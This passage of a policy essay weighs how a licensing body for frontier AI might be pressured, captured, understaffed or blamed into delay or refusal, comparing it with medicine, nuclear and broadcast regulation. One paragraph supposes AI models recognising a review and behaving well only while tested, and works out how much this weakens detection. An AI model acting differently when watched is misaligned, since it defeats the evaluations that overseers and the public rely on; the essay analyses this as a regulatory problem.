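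Governments also tend to want their own AI companies to win. Guha and colleagues expect licensing to increase worries about international competition if other countries do not restrict their developers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) points out that the Trump administration could treat foreign regulation of American models as overreach, so a British licensing body might face pressure from abroad too. Under this pressure, a licensing body would be blamed much more for delay than if only one company complained.

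The same paper describes a dispute over whether Britain's AI Security Institute should become the regulator. Some people think it should, since it already has the experts. Others fear that companies would cooperate less with a body that could punish them. The paper suggests keeping the institute separate and having it advise an independent regulator. That would protect voluntary information sharing, but the regulator would still need some experts of its own. Without them, it would defer to the institute instead of the companies.

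### Reasons to expect delay or refusal

Public fear could push officials the other way. Guha and colleagues compare the alarm about AI with the panic over synthetic biology in 2010, when people worried that amateurs would build viruses at home. Those disasters did not happen, and they think governments tend to regulate dangers that people dread. They were writing in 2023 about much weaker models, so the comparison is less reassuring now. But if the public is frightened, an official who approves a model that later causes harm can expect far more blame. In the example above, raising that blame from 100 to 10,000 would stop her approving any model with more than a 0.05 percent chance of harm, even if delay counted 5 against her.

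Carpenter and Ezell warn against a cruder form of this caution. Because nobody can list everything a capable model might do, officials have to imagine disasters that have never happened. They can always imagine one that ends the world, so an office that refused licences on that ground alone would refuse every applicant. Carpenter and Ezell want officials to consider how people would respond to the danger as well. That takes more work than writing down the worst case, so an office short of time might skip it and refuse the licence.

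Established professions might lobby for refusal too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator, predicts that AI will threaten teachers, lawyers, doctors and media companies, among others. Those groups would want any regulator they influenced to slow AI down. This might be easier through a licensing body than through a court, because they would only need to raise enough questions to keep a reviewer busy.

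Some critics worry more about arbitrary vetoes than about caution. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, predicts that officials with the power to approve models would punish companies their political superiors dislike. His main evidence is the export controls of June 2026. No licensing body imposed those controls, so they support his fear of political refusals better than they support his objection to licensing by statute.

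Even under a statute, a licensing body needs staff to explain a refusal in public. If it had not done the tests, it could not write a convincing refusal, and the company might win on appeal. Asking for more data and leaving the application open would be easier, since a company usually has more trouble challenging a request for data than a refusal. Such a request may be a stalling tactic, but it may also be needed because the first application for an unfamiliar model is incomplete.

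Londoño also predicts capture, which can coexist with vetoes because a regulator could approve models from firms it favours and refuse everyone else's. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, describes a milder version of capture at that agency, which oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. The agency originally expected broadcasters to promote diversity, competition and fairness, but the industry gradually weakened those expectations, while the licences kept competitors out.

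Understaffing could have a similar effect on AI companies without any lobbying. A large developer can afford a compliance department that submits complete files and answers questions overnight. A newcomer's application would take longer to review, so a busy office might put it aside. Guha and colleagues warn that heavy requirements could work as a partial ban on smaller developers. An overall approval rate would hide this, because the office could be approving the leading companies with little scrutiny while the others waited.

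### Whether a weak review is better than none

Some people who fear advanced AI would welcome a slow regulator. *The regulatory option*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, concerns a proposal to use regulation mainly to buy time. Its proponent argues that if AI is likely to wipe out humanity before anyone learns to control it, the usual complaints about regulators become arguments in their favour. One commenter adds that a regulator that sometimes approves the wrong model still slows companies down, and that a mistaken approval does not make the model more dangerous.

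How much an approval requirement slows AI development depends on which step needs approval. If a company must wait 90 days to release a model, its staff can still use that model and train the next one during the wait, so the delay would affect customers more than research. Requiring a permit to train would slow development itself, but officials would have to judge a model that did not exist yet, with even less evidence than they would have before a release.

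Another commenter objects that approval would give companies cover for activities that are not obviously dangerous. Some of Bernard Madoff's investors, for example, took comfort from examinations that had never tested his trades. A wrongly issued approval could persuade a hospital or bank to rely on a model more than it otherwise would, even if the model itself did not change. Others in the discussion fear that the cost of compliance would force small groups to stop their safety research but barely affect rich companies.

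Requiring approval can also make companies more careful, even before an official reviews an application. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a company tests more when it expects the regulator to demand more evidence than the company would demand of itself. A company that will need approval for future products also has a reason to behave well now. Both incentives depend on the regulator reading the evidence and sometimes refusing approval. Once companies learn that every application succeeds, they have little reason to run an expensive test that might reveal a problem. A weak review would therefore be better than none if it provided useful time or made companies more careful, but a pure formality would do little of either and could mislead the public.

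### Where AI differs from medicines and reactors

A licensing body for frontier AI would probably have few applicants. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can train frontier models, and only once or twice a year. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works better in an industry dominated by a few firms, though they say this is unproven. If the hypothetical office received six applications a year instead of 12, its 20 reviewers could give each one a full review and have 400 days left over. Having few applicants is therefore one of the best reasons to think an AI licensing body could do its job, provided that reviewing updates does not use up the time saved.

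But having few applicants also makes each decision more visible. This raises both kinds of blame in the formula, so it does not clearly favour approval or refusal.

Guha and colleagues expect better training methods to give cheaper models the abilities that once required enormous computing power, which would increase the number of developers who need a licence. They note that Hugging Face already hosted more than 120,000 models in 2023, although very few of those would have counted as frontier models. If the invented office could set its own threshold, it could keep up by raising it until only six or seven models a year needed a licence. Its queue would stop growing, and it would report that it had fully reviewed every application. The other five or six models would go on sale unreviewed, as they would if the office's silence counted as consent, but fewer people would notice.

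*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic. It uses aviation, drug and nuclear regulation as models, and claims that an AI scheme would necessarily be more flexible than its predecessors. Flexible rules could help with frequent updates, but someone has to decide when to relax them. If the regulator has too few staff to do that carefully, companies will make more of those decisions.

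AI models may also behave differently during a test, a worry that Carpenter and Ezell raised in 2024 and one reason outside assessors now want to work inside the companies. If half of all dangerous models recognise the review and behave well throughout it, a review that would otherwise catch nine in ten of them catches only 45 percent. A model that passes then has about a 1.1 percent chance of being dangerous, instead of 0.2 percent. The reviewer who faces blame of 5 for delay would still approve it, but the one who faces blame of 1 would now hold back even the models that passed.

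She would need another kind of evidence, such as records of how the model behaved in ordinary use or an analysis of what happens inside it, because more colleagues running the same test would not help. Carpenter and Ezell recommend combining several methods for this reason. The company holds most of that evidence, so an office that can't rely on behavioural tests would depend even more on the access the company gives it.

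The decision to release an open model is especially hard to reverse, because anyone can download the model and people will keep their copies whatever officials order. By contrast, a drug regulator can withdraw a medicine, and the company behind a closed model can switch it off, as Anthropic did within hours in June 2026. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order such a shutdown in certain emergencies.

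This should make a sensible office stricter about open models. If a prompt shutdown cut the blame for harm from 100 to 10, the expected blame for approving an unreviewed closed model would fall to 0.2, and even the cautious reviewer would approve it. The expected blame for an open model would still be 2, so she would wait. But waiting would also delay the work of outside researchers, who can study an open model freely and may find flaws that its developer missed.

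Refusing a licence may not keep a similar model out of the country, either. The former communications chairman compares unlicensed AI to pirate radio. His agency once traced an illegal station to a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and it sends out direction-finding vehicles to look for others. Large training runs are easier to detect because they need big data centres, but a copied model can run almost anywhere. Looking for unlicensed models would also take staff away from reviewing applications. If the invented office assigned four of its 20 reviewers to that work, it could complete only 5.3 full reviews a year, and its queue would reach 20 applications after three years instead of 16.
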